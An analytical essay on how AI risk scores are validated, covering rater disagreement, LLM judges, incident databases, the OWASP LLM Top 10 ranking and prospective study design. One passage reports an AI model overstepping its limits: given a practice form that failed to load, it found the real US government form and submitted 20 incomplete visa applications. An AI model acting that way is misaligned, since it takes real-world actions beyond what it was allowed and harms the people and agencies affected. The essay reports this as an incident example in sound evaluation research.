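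One CVSS rating, Scope, records whether exploiting a flaw affects anything beyond the vulnerable component. On all five flaws the researchers checked, about 60% of participants said no and 40% said yes. Agreement was between 0.04 and 0.08 on Finn's coefficient, where 0 is the level expected from random ratings and 1 is perfect agreement. Participants also split 58% to 42% on whether an attack using malicious code stored in a web page requires the victim to do anything. The official examples count visiting the page as an action by the victim, but about 30% of participants had never read the documentation. Those who consulted it while scoring were more accurate, whereas years of experience made no difference.

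Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same weaknesses again, along with two new ones. Of these participants, 68% put at least one of the repeated weaknesses in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 27 moved up and 24 moved down, which looks more like noise than people learning to be stricter.

Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose ratings that experts had called contentious, so these figures probably overstate everyday disagreement. But the flaws included the top three types on a well-known list of dangerous weaknesses, so analysts can't dismiss them as unusual. The study also found that people sometimes decide on a score first and then choose inputs that produce it. One participant arbitrarily selected "physical" as the attack vector to force a Low score.

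Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, instead compared published scores for 44,180 flaws that had been scored by both the US National Vulnerability Database and the companies or other organisations that register flaws. For 73% of these organisations, at least half of the flaws differed from the database on one or more of the eight ratings. Individual organisations were also inconsistent in their own scoring. For example, 47% of the groups of Microsoft flaws with identical descriptions, weakness types and affected products contained different ratings. The scorers weren't blind to each other's scores and sometimes had different information, so the results describe the published data rather than the raters' skill.

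The data have improved since January 2025. The share of organisations whose score for the median flaw differs from the database's fell from 48% to 16%, and very short descriptions became much rarer. But the calculation of that share counts a flaw as agreed if only the organisation scored it, so part of the fall could be because fewer flaws have a separate score from the database.

CVSS 4.0, on which AIVSS builds, no longer has a Scope rating, but disagreement between raters is still a problem for newer AI scores. If experienced analysts split 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question with official guidance, we can't assume that reviewers using *CORTEX* will agree on whether a chatbot's social sensitivity is 0.6 or 0.8.

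### Evidence from AI risk ratings

The most direct test of an AI risk score had more encouraging results. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) used AIVSS to score threats to a Google protocol that lets AI agents make payments. One person scored the threats first, then eight others independently rated a sample of 25. Each of the eight rated 15 threats, including five that they all rated. Raters filled in 21 ratings per threat and the researchers calculated the scores, which made it harder for raters to aim for a particular result.

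Pairs of raters put the same threat in the same severity band 92% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80, but with only 25 cases this estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.52 to 0.98. Gwet's AC2 was 0.98. It is less sensitive than kappa to rare categories, and the version used here gives substantial credit for ratings that are close but not identical.

These figures measure agreement on the bands, and raters can agree on a band while disagreeing about the ratings behind it. In the version of AIVSS that the raters used (0.5), changing one agent factor by half a point moves the score by only 0.24, while the Medium band runs from 4.0 to 6.9. Aviv and colleagues also added rules for applying AIVSS, such as when to count self-modification. Their result is good evidence that people can apply AIVSS consistently with such rules, but doesn't show that they would without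 them.

Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, asked people to judge what AI agents did in risky situations. (The test is separate from the *AURA* score.) Three people labelled each of 243 samples, and each sample posed one of three questions:

| Question | Samples | Observed agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far did the agent's reasoning recognise the risk? | 82 | 64% | 0.512 |
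| What type of action did it take? | 77 | 78% | 0.729 |
| Was the action safe? | 84 | 89% | 0.759 |
| All questions | 243 | 77% | 0.742 |

The overall alpha of 0.742 exceeds 0.667, a common minimum for tentative conclusions, but it overstates how well the raters agreed. The average of the alphas for the three separate questions, weighted by number of samples, is only about 0.67. The published numbers are consistent with pooling the labels for all three questions, as if someone guessing at random might answer "refuses" when asked whether an action was safe. Pooling raises alpha by making chance agreement look rarer. The separate alphas are more informative, and the lowest is for the question that asked raters to judge a degree of risk awareness.

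In *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026) describe a panel at a global bank that scored ten platforms from 1 to 10 on nine capabilities. They recommend reporting agreement between raters as an ICC or Krippendorff's alpha, but couldn't calculate either because nobody had kept the individual raters' scores.

The researchers were able to calculate Cronbach's alpha, which measures whether ratings of the nine capabilities rise and fall together, not whether raters agree. It was 0.98, which they interpret as a halo effect, where a panellist's overall impression of a vendor's demonstration influences every rating. The platforms stayed in the same tiers under two other sets of weights, which would be expected if the nine ratings mostly reflected one overall opinion.

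Ali and colleagues recommend the ICC for the panel's average score, which is more reliable than any one member's score. If single raters have an ICC of 0.5, the average of ten has an ICC of 0.91. A retailer that relies on one reviewer needs the single-rater ICC.

There is less evidence about how people judge the severity of actual AI incidents. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), coders checked their agreement on 150 of 1,331 incidents involving children. Agreement was acceptable on the category of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed and which incidents to flag as worst cases. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three coders labelled five security incidents and disagreed most about harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third.

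### Language models as raters

Language models can rate thousands of cases cheaply, and some incident trackers already depend on them. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses one to label the severity of harm in reports from the AI Incident Database. MIT says that the model agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, and that an article with the evidence is coming. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that used only ten incidents.

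In two of three studies of related tasks, models agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compared one model, on a single run, with people at judging whether incidents matched a monitoring question. For one topic, average kappa was 0.69 between the model and people and 0.56 between people. For another, it was 0.81 and 0.68. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) found the same pattern in 300 records of how organisations responded to incidents. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), by contrast, ChatGPT's labels overlapped with people's by about 0.55, compared with 0.71 between people.

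A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other just because it makes fewer random errors. If two people each mislabel 20% of yes-or-no cases, independently of each other, they agree on 68% of them. A model that mislabels 10%, also independently, agrees with each person on 74%. But a model that had learned a common human misconception would also agree with people who share it.

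Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three models are each wrong on 20% of yes-or-no cases. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 10.4% of cases and all three are wrong on 0.8%. If they always make the same errors, both figures are 20%.

In *AURA-Eval*, a panel of five models matched the human label on 76.5% of samples overall and on 97.7% of the samples where all five agreed. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) similarly treats agreement among three models as a sign of confidence. Using agreement to decide which cases need human review is sensible, as long as people also check a sample of the unanimous cases, where errors shared by all the models would otherwise go unnoticed.

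Models used as judges may also favour their own developer's products. Shang and colleagues tested this on the three-model panel they used for their main results, replacing any judge from the same company as the model under evaluation with one from another company. The share of actions rated safe changed by at most 2.0 percentage points, which could be chance. However, replacing one of the three judges wouldn't reveal a bias that all the judges share.

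In *Toward AI epidemiology*, Tempest-Walters (2026) proposes using a language model to grade the advice that AI systems give to professionals, and acknowledges that having one opaque model judge another is circular. The proposal includes checks for self-preference, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and verbosity (favouring longer answers). The retailer could run simple versions of the last two checks on its own cases. It could add a sentence saying that the manager believes the agent is safe, or pad the description without adding facts, and check that the rating stays the same.

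Tempest-Walters also ran the judge twice on a small published dataset and got the same scores. This check is necessary but easy to pass, because the settings kept randomness low. It also can't detect bias, since a biased judge can give the same biased scores both times.

### What disagreement can mean, and what to do about it

When raters assume the same facts and still choose different levels, the anchors are probably too vague. The remedy is to rewrite them with examples and test them on new cases. Engineers did this in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of 156 failures in services that run AI models. Two raters labelled a pilot sample, discussed their disagreements and revised the rulebook. A later check on 31 incidents gave a kappa of 0.89. The labels were causes of failure, which may be easier to agree on than severity.

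Raters may instead disagree because they fill gaps in the case description with different assumptions. Zhang and colleagues describe a flaw in runC, a program that runs software in isolated containers. Two organisations that shared one description of the flaw rated the attack as complex, while two that shared a different description rated it as simple. Asking raters to write down their assumptions can show which fact is missing, and they can rate the case again once they have it. Sometimes the fact isn't available to anyone. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) concludes that some uncertainty about the cause, extent and severity of incidents is unavoidable. In those cases, it is better to report a range of ratings than to force a consensus, because the range shows the uncertainty.

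Raters can disagree without any of them being wrong if they are assessing different things. A Linux distributor that turns on a protective feature by default can reasonably rate a flaw lower than the original developer does. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found kappas of about zero between CVSS and other systems for ranking vulnerabilities, but those systems measure different things, so the result isn't evidence that the raters were careless.

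Two reviewers can understand the scale perfectly and still give different scores because their values differ. For example, one reviewer of the refund agent may think that wrongly refusing a customer is worse than losing £100, while another doesn't. Better instructions won't resolve this. Someone with the authority to decide should set the trade-off and record it, rather than average the two ratings, which would only hide the dispute.

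Raters can also agree on a wrong score. For the runC flaw, three of the four organisations said an attacker needed no special privileges. Two analysts who had carried out the attack said it required root privileges inside the container, the highest level on the scale. Adding more raters who worked from the same descriptions might only have enlarged the majority.

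## What comparisons with recorded incidents have found

Reviewers can agree on a score and still be wrong, so the score also needs comparing with failures that have happened. Public databases now hold thousands of AI incidents, and researchers have used them to check an expert ranking of risks, a computed severity score and the warnings that companies give investors. The results depend heavily on how incidents get into the databases.

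### Who records AI incidents

| Record | Who supplies the entries | What counts | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | Anyone can submit a report, and human editors review it | Harms and near harms involving AI | 6,173 reports in May 2026 |
| AIAAIC Repository | The project's own curators | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation | 2,034 incidents in one collection up to June 2026 |
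| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Mostly automated grouping of news reports | Harms, and hazards that could lead to harm | 6,129 incidents that the first two lack |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | A language model adds labels to AIID reports | Same as the AIID | Depends on the AIID |
| Vulnerability databases | Software companies and others who register flaws | Flaws in software, whether or not anyone has exploited them | 6,297 AI-related entries in the OWASP study below |

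The AIID total comes from *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) and counts reports, several of which can describe the same event. The database had 4,406 reports about 869 incidents, roughly five reports per incident, when Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues used it in January 2025 for *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025). The AIAAIC figure comes from *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026), a tool that suggests past incidents relevant to a new product.

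Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged the first three databases and removed duplicates. They found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, of which 2,872 were in the AIID or AIAAIC. The MIT tracker adds no incidents of its own, so agreement between it and the AIID would not be independent confirmation.

Incidents can be hard to count. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The State Department processed none of them. A database could count this as 20 incidents, as one, or as none if it only includes events that caused actual harm.

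In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) list other known problems with incident databases, including uneven coverage of sources, uncertain facts and dependence on manual work. They built a larger dataset by searching hundreds of millions of news articles. To match articles about the same event, they kept only those that identified who was involved, which AI system it was, what happened, and when or where. This makes the records more dependable but leaves out vaguer reports, and a dataset built from news articles cannot include failures that were never reported.

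### What NIST's 2026 workshop found missing

In May 2026, more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on managing AI incidents. NIST published the findings on November 2 as Internal Report 8621. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's notice announcing the report, says the main areas for future work include monitoring systems and collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents, and clarifying what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for. NIST also plans to update its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and to explore new resources that would help developers prepare.

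These gaps make a score harder to validate. If the retailer keeps no logs, nobody can establish whether its refund agent paid out improperly. If the retailer and the model's developer each expect the other to report a failure, there may be no record of it.

At the workshop, Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, suggested a mandatory, federally overseen collection of first-hand incident reports, a channel for anonymous reports, and a register of AI systems set up before any incidents occur. The register would be especially useful for validation because it would include systems that never failed, which are needed to tell whether systems with low scores fail less often than those with high scores. NIST's workshop slides also describe work on ISO/IEC 25870, which covers the data an AI incident report should contain.

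### How the OWASP study compared experts with incidents

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the security risks of software built on large language models. Organisations use it to decide which risks get safeguards and tests. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson compared the experts' ranking for the 2026 edition with incident records, in six steps:

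1. About 29 practitioners scored 20 candidate risks by importance, which gave the expert ranking.
2. Lambros and Wilson collected 7,714 records and could label 6,639 of them. Of these, 6,297 came from vulnerability databases and 342 from AIAAIC.
3. Three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) independently assigned each record to one of the 20 risks or marked it as out of scope.
4. A person checked samples of the labels to estimate precision, the share of records under each risk that really belong there. It ranged from 93% for prompt injection down to 13% for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical representations that AI systems use to search text.
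5. A Bayesian model corrected each risk's count for labelling errors. It produced a range of plausible ranks for each risk instead of a single rank.
6. Lambros and Wilson compared the two rankings, leaving out three risks that the records couldn't measure properly.

Weighted kappa between the rankings was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. The data are therefore compatible with no agreement beyond chance, but also with moderate agreement. The five largest disagreements were:

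| Risk | Expert rank | Incident rank (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 (4–18) |
| Poisoning an agent's persistent memory | 4 | 16 (6–20) |
| Exploiting the interface between a model and its tools | 7 | 16 (6–20) |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 (1–5) |
| Use of language models as weapons | 17 | 8 (3–15) |

Some disagreement between the rankings is reasonable because the experts rated importance, which can include how severe an attack would be, while the model estimated how often incidents occur. Attacks on an agent's memory are also new, so experts may anticipate them before many appear in public records.

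Lambros and Wilson attribute the 863 incidents in the last row to a broad definition that includes deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation, but this doesn't fit their own numbers. Only 342 of their records come from AIAAIC, which is based on news reports, so at least 521 of the 863 must come from databases of software flaws. Those entries are more likely to be labelling errors than deepfakes.

### Why low precision should lower a count

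Lambros and Wilson write that risks with low precision get "large upward corrections" because much of their count is noise. This is the wrong way round. The usual correction is:

true count = labelled count × precision ÷ recall

Recall is the share of genuine cases that the labelling finds. Suppose the models put 100 records under vector and embedding weaknesses. With a precision of 13%, only 13 are genuine. If recall is 50%, those 13 are half of the genuine cases, so the true count is 26. Low precision always lowers the estimate, which can exceed 100 only if recall is lower than precision, here below 13%.

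For 16 of the 20 risks, nobody measured recall or precision on the AIAAIC records, so the model starts from an assumed recall of about 1% and assumes a precision of about 50%. Taken at face value, these assumptions turn each labelled record into about 51 genuine cases. Seven labelled records would then imply 357 genuine cases, more than the 342 AIAAIC records in the whole study.

The assumption is also very uncertain, with a middle 90% that runs from 0.05% to 2.9%. Dividing by the lower figure gives a count 57 times as high as dividing by the upper one, which helps to explain why some risks could plausibly rank anywhere from 6th to 20th. The wide intervals rightly reflect missing information, but they also mean that the records provide little evidence of where those risks should rank.

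### What the study means by "robust"

The expert ranking comes from votes, so it doesn't depend on how the incidents are labelled. Lambros and Wilson nevertheless conclude that the ranking is robust because it didn't change when they relabelled the incidents with four other classifiers and checked them against human labels.

The tests are evidence that the incident ranking is fairly stable. The original labels had a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over categories) of 0.863, while the four challengers scored between 0.691 and 0.744. The incident ranking also correlated at 0.918 with a ranking based on human labels. This stability makes poor labelling a less likely explanation for the difference between the incident ranking and the experts' ranking. If anything, it is slight evidence against the experts' ranking.

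The tests are also less independent than they appear. Three of the four challengers are models that were also used for labelling in step 3. One reviewer, the project's author, decided all 1,200 human labels. Lambros and Wilson used these labels both for calibrating the correction and as the answer key.

This reviewer labelled each incident blind, then saw the models' votes and made a final decision. The blind labels differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time, but the final labels differed in only 553 cases (46%). If the 75% applies to all 1,200 incidents, the reviewer switched to the models' answer in at least about 350 cases. Some of those switches may have corrected the reviewer's mistakes, but they also moved the final labels, which are meant to test the models, closer to the models' own answers.

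The text also describes the labels inconsistently. In one part, the three models label 2,394 records as out of scope. In another, the classifier used for the ranking never applies that label and assigns every record to a risk, although about 38% of the human-labelled sample belonged to none.

A separate set of 46 incidents involving AI agents gave only modest support. Lambros and Wilson classified these incidents, and 26% of their labels matched those that other OWASP contributors had assigned.

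### How the 0.75/0.25 blend works

The 2026 list combines the two rankings, with a weight of 0.75 on the expert vote and 0.25 on the incident data. Lambros and Wilson put both on a common scale first, but a simplified version using only ranks shows how the weights affect the order. Prompt injection, 1st in the expert vote and 12th in the incident data, gets 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75. Misinformation, 13th and 2nd, gets 0.75 × 13 + 0.25 × 2 = 10.25. Lower scores rank higher, so prompt injection is placed above misinformation. Swapping the weights gives 9.25 and 4.75, which reverses the order.

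Lambros and Wilson chose these weights because they consider the incident data a useful but noisy correction to an expert list. This is a defensible choice, but it means that the final list will resemble the expert vote whatever the incidents show. If the two signals have equal spread and no correlation at all, the correlation between the blend and the vote is still:

0.75 ÷ √(0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.95

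Replacing the incident data with random numbers would produce a list much like the experts' list. Three of the ten published risks are also ranked by the experts' vote alone, because the incident records didn't yield a usable estimate.

Wilson founded and leads the Top 10, and Lambros co-leads it, so they are testing their own list. They disclose this, call the work exploratory and ask for a second person to check the human labels. They also report the weak agreement prominently and have published their labels and code. The figures are therefore more trustworthy than the conclusion that the expert ranking is robust.

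### A severity score compared with CVSS and incident costs

Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, tested a severity score for individual weaknesses. They used a graph neural network, a model that learns from a network of linked items. The predicted severity of a software flaw depends partly on the products, online discussions and attack techniques connected to it. They then compared the predictions with two outside measures:

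| Comparison | Cases | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS base score | 651 flaws | 0.63 |
| Recorded cost of incidents in the AIID | 87 incidents | 0.58 |

The correlation with CVSS is weak evidence because the model learned from CVSS. Its training target is 0.5 × the CVSS base score + 0.3 × the exploitability score + 0.2 × the impact score. The base score is itself a formula combining exploitability and impact. Substituting that formula shows that, for any flaw with some impact, the target is about:

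0.55 × impact + 0.54 × exploitability − 0.88

The target therefore contains no information from outside CVSS. The model's inputs also include the individual CVSS ratings, from which the official formula gives the base score exactly. Applying that formula would give a correlation of 1, so the model's correlation of 0.63 mainly shows that it reproduces part of its input. Showing that CVSS measures harm would require separate evidence.

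The comparison with costs is more valuable because money lost is an actual outcome. With 87 cases, a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.42 to 0.71, so the relationship is probably real if the data are sound. However, the network contains flaws, attack techniques and related items but no incidents, so each incident's severity must have been derived from some link to those items. Foundjem and colleagues also list the AIID as a source for their monitoring system. To show that the score predicts costs, they would need to establish that no information about the 87 incidents influenced the score.

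They also report that the ten most severe predictions matched the ten most costly incidents with a precision of 0.78, where precision is the number of matches divided by ten. A single run could give 0.7 or 0.8 but not 0.78, so the figure can't be right as defined unless it is an average over several runs.

Sixteen analysts in a security centre also tried the score for two weeks. Sorting alerts by predicted severity cut the average time before an analyst first acted from 37 minutes to 28. This is a practical benefit, but it doesn't show whether the alerts at the front of the queue were the most serious.

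### Company warnings and later incidents

Researchers can test a company's risk disclosures to investors much as they would test a risk score, because the disclosures are dated and can be compared with later incidents. US securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the disclosures that the companies involved made before and after them. Language models sorted the incidents and disclosures into 24 types of risk, and the main model agreed closely with a human coder on samples of each (kappas of 0.92 and 0.89).

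| | Risk type disclosed before the incident | Not disclosed before |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed in the next filing | 845 | 99 |
| Not disclosed in the next filing | 7 | 950 |

Companies had warned of the relevant type of risk in 852 cases, or 45%. In the other 1,049 cases, they added it to their next filing only 99 times, or 9%. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information that people rely on.

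This difference makes sense given the purpose of the filings. A security breach costs the company money, whereas damage to public debate usually doesn't.

The result depends on how finely the researchers divide the risks. The share of incidents never disclosed falls from 50% to 42% with seven broad categories instead of 24 types, and to 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts. Independent coders agreed that the disclosure described the harm in 89 of 94 sampled incidents with a matching disclosure both before and after.

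The comparison starts from incidents, so it can't show how often companies warn about risks that never materialise. A company that listed all 24 types in every filing would have warned of every incident, but its warnings wouldn't help readers tell risks apart. Allmendinger and colleagues describe a precedent in cybersecurity, where earlier research found that companies' disclosures were associated with later breaches, but that the link weakened after regulators issued guidance in 2011 and companies began disclosing cybersecurity risk regardless of their exposure to it.

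Developers' lists of risks also have gaps. Rao and colleagues compared the AIID with nearly 3,000 risks from developers' descriptions of their models, and with a collection of risks identified by researchers. Malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of incidents, but both developers and researchers gave them relatively little attention. A scoring scheme that takes its categories from either list could therefore underrepresent some of the most commonly reported harms.

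### Counts are not rates

Incident databases don't usually record exposure, so researchers can't turn their counts into rates. Suppose a database has 200 incidents involving customer-service chatbots and 20 involving medical triage tools, but the chatbots handled 200 times as many conversations. The triage tools then had twenty times as many incidents per conversation. A score that bases likelihood on counts, like *CORTEX*, would wrongly rank the chatbots as more likely to cause an incident in a given conversation.

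Trends have the same problem. Tang and colleagues' collection has 346 AIAAIC incidents for the 18 months up to October 2024 (19 a month) and 1,688 for the next 20 months (84 a month). If use of AI grew more than fourfold, the number of reported incidents per use could have fallen. McGregor argues for measuring harm on a "miles traveled basis", as with cars, and points out that autonomous vehicles can become more common while getting safer per mile.

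Foundjem and colleagues recognise that popular tools collect more reports, and propose dividing each tool's number of vulnerabilities by its total number of reported incidents. This compares the mix of problems reported for each tool, but it can't show which tool is safer to use because it doesn't account for how much each one is used. For example, if one tool has 10 data leaks among 100 reports and another has 1 among 10, leaks make up 10% of the reports for both.

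Because the retailer knows how many requests its refund agent handles, it can calculate an incident rate from its own logs, which isn't possible with a public database.

### Reporting follows news interest

Most incidents reach public databases through journalists. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the companies involved reported fewer than 2% of incidents themselves. The databases therefore overrepresent newsworthy incidents. Suppose that deepfakes of celebrities and improper refunds each occur 1,000 times a year, but journalists cover 30% of the deepfakes and 1% of the refunds. A database would then contain 300 deepfakes and 10 refunds.

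Correcting for this requires an estimate of how many events go unreported. Ten improper refunds in the database would mean 1,000 actual ones if journalists cover 1% of them, or 500 if they cover 2%, and nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth.

Counting reports instead of incidents makes the distortion worse. *RiskNet* notes that most incidents in the AIID and AIAAIC have only a few reports, while the largest have 40 or 50. A researcher who counted reports would give one widely covered event as much weight as dozens of obscure ones.

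If developers comply, new reporting rules will probably also increase the number of recorded incidents, even if their AI systems are no more dangerous than before. According to Hoefer, a White House task force said in October 2026 that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it has begun designing a process for this.

A score can influence which incidents people find. Suppose two of the retailer's agents each make 100 improper refunds. The retailer checks half of the refunds from the agent with the higher score and 5% of those from the other. On average, it will find 50 improper refunds by the first agent and 5 by the second. The score will seem to have predicted a tenfold difference in improper refunds, but that difference comes entirely from the share of each agent's refunds that the retailer checked.

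### When the same incidents set and test a score

A comparison is circular if the incidents used to test a score also helped to set it. Suppose 20 kinds of failure are equally common, each averaging five recorded incidents a year. In any one year, some might have two and others eight by chance. If a developer bases likelihood ratings on these counts, the ratings will agree almost perfectly with that year's incidents. But on average they will have no correlation with the next year's, because the differences between the counts were due to chance.

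*CORTEX* takes its likelihood ratings from the AIID, so comparing them with the same incidents would be circular. Testing it on the MIT tracker would also be circular, because the tracker labels AIID reports. *RiskNet* also includes AIID and AIAAIC records, so a researcher would have to remove these before using *RiskNet* as an independent check.

Using later incidents solves only part of the problem. In the example of deepfakes and refunds, the database would probably again contain about 300 deepfakes and 10 refunds the following year. A score based on the first year's counts would predict the second year's counts very well, even though the two events are equally common, because both counts reflect what journalists write about. A fair test therefore needs outcomes from a different source, such as transaction logs or an audit of randomly chosen cases.

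Language models can introduce another kind of circularity. Tang and colleagues trained *RiskLens* on relevance ratings from GPT-4o, then had a language model judge its suggestions against those of a simpler system. The judge preferred *RiskLens* in 86.2% of comparisons, and in 85.3% for products from a later period. The preference therefore held up over time, but nobody checked whether the suggested failures later happened.

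## Designing a test that a score could fail

When researchers compare a score with past incidents, they can keep adjusting the weights, the list of incidents or the definition of harm until the score looks good. A prospective study prevents this because the researchers fix those choices and score the systems before seeing which ones cause harm. They also state beforehand which results would count against the score.

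### The study, step by step

Suppose a retail trade association wants to test the method that gave the refund agent a score of 12. A single retailer has too few agents for the test, so the association recruits members that run them.

1. Freeze the score. The association publishes the formula, the rating instructions and the tier boundaries, and leaves them alone until the study ends. If a retailer changes an agent's model or permissions, the association records the date and treats the result as a new agent, because the old score no longer describes it.

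2. Define the population, such as every agent that can pay refunds on 1 January. Members can't choose which of their agents to enter, or they might leave out the ones they worry about.

3. Score every agent before anyone knows the outcomes, and have a third party store the dated scores.

4. Record exposure, here the number of refund requests that each agent handles each month.

5. Fix what counts as an incident and who decides. One definition is a payment of at least £100 that the retailer's policy doesn't allow. Auditors who can't see the scores check the same share of every agent's refunds.

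6. Follow every agent for a year. If a retailer withdraws one early, the association records when and why, since retailers may withdraw the agents that are failing.

7. Compare the score with simple rivals, such as the agent's autonomy level alone or its number of users alone.

The last step, comparing the composite score with a simpler measure, is easy to leave out, and a score can look impressive without it. If the retailers can identify the riskier of two agents 72% of the time using the score and 71% of the time using the number of users, they could skip the ratings and count users. The association should therefore decide before the test how large an advantage would justify the extra work.

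### Measuring whether the score worked

The simplest measure is the incident rate in each tier, which should rise from Low to High. A second measure is the probability that an agent with an incident had a higher score than an agent without one. Suppose two agents with incidents scored 12 and 20, and three without scored 6, 12 and 15. Of the six possible pairs, four are in the right order, one is tied and one is in the wrong order. A tie counts as half, so the result is 4.5 ÷ 6 = 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5. Medical researchers call this measure the AUROC, or AUC.

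Hospitals have many times tested the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial score that warns staff about patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The results show how much a test's design matters. The model's developer reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled three outside studies and got 0.65. The trade association should likewise have someone other than the score's developer run the study.

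The unit of analysis can matter even more. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the model's second version on 31,951 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, and 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately. If retailers rescore their agents monthly, the association has to say beforehand which month's score the test will use.

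A threshold that works in one place may not work in another. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, but the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one institution and 37 at another. Retailers that share a score might also need different thresholds for human approval.

If the score is a probability, the association can also check its calibration. Forecasts that are right on average can still be too extreme. *Perioperative risk scores* gives the example of a medical model that forecasts a risk near 100% for patients whose observed risk is 75%, and near 0% for patients whose observed risk is 25%.

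### How many systems the study needs

Suppose 4% of High-tier agents and 2% of Low-tier agents have an incident each year. The association wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% power), and a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none. The usual approximation for the number of agents in each tier is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and error rate, and p₁ and p₂ are the two incident rates. Here n = 7.85 × 0.058 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,140. The required number depends heavily on how common incidents are:

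| Yearly incident rates | Systems needed per tier |
|---|---|
| 8% and 2% | about 200 |
| 4% and 2% | about 1,140 |
| 0.4% and 0.2% | about 11,700 |
| 0.02% and 0.01% | about 235,000 |

In the second row, the association would follow 2,280 agents and expect about 68 of them to have incidents. The formula also assumes that agents fail independently, which is doubtful when many use the same language model. If groups of 20 agents share a model and incidents within a group have a correlation of 0.05, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, to about 2,220 agents per tier.

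A retailer can't avoid this by counting requests instead of agents. From a million requests to one agent, it could measure that agent's failure rate precisely, but it would learn very little about whether agents with higher scores fail more often.

A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. If 300 agents run for a year without an incident, the true yearly rate could still be almost 1%, because a 1% rate would produce no incidents about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the yearly rate is 3 divided by the number of system-years without an incident. To show that a disaster happens less than once in 10,000 system-years, the association would need about 30,000 system-years without one.

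This rules out validating a score for rare disasters by waiting for them to happen and counting them. A study could show that the score forecasts ordinary improper refunds, but an error that bankrupts a retailer might have different causes. The probability of such an error has to be estimated by other methods, such as modelling the steps that lead to it.

### When safeguards prevent the predicted harm

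A useful score changes what people do, and that can make it look wrong. Suppose that retailers require staff approval for refunds by High-tier agents, and that staff prevent three quarters of the incidents:

| | High tier | Low tier |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in the tier | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would have an incident without approval | 40 | 20 |
| Staff prevent the incident | 30 | 0 |
| Have an incident | 10 | 20 |

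The score ranked the tiers correctly, but the recorded incidents make the ranking look backwards. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes the same effect in hospitals. A model forecasts dangerously low blood pressure, doctors treat the patient in time, and the model then seems to have overestimated the risk. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) calls this treatment-induced bias and distinguishes it from real miscalibration.

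Acting on a score can also make it look better than it is. If a retailer stops maintaining its High-tier agents because it plans to replace them, those agents may fail more often, which would seem to confirm the score. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that a medical model can harm patients this way and still separate high-risk from low-risk patients well. It also shows that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decisions, because using it changed nothing. Some loss of calibration can therefore be a sign that the safeguards work.

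One remedy is to score agents before they have safeguards and stop counting an agent's incidents once its retailer adds safeguards. But retailers will probably add them to the highest-scoring agents first, so the study would have the least data on the agents that matter most. The association could instead keep the scores secret until the study ends, but that would be hard to defend if a score pointed to serious danger.

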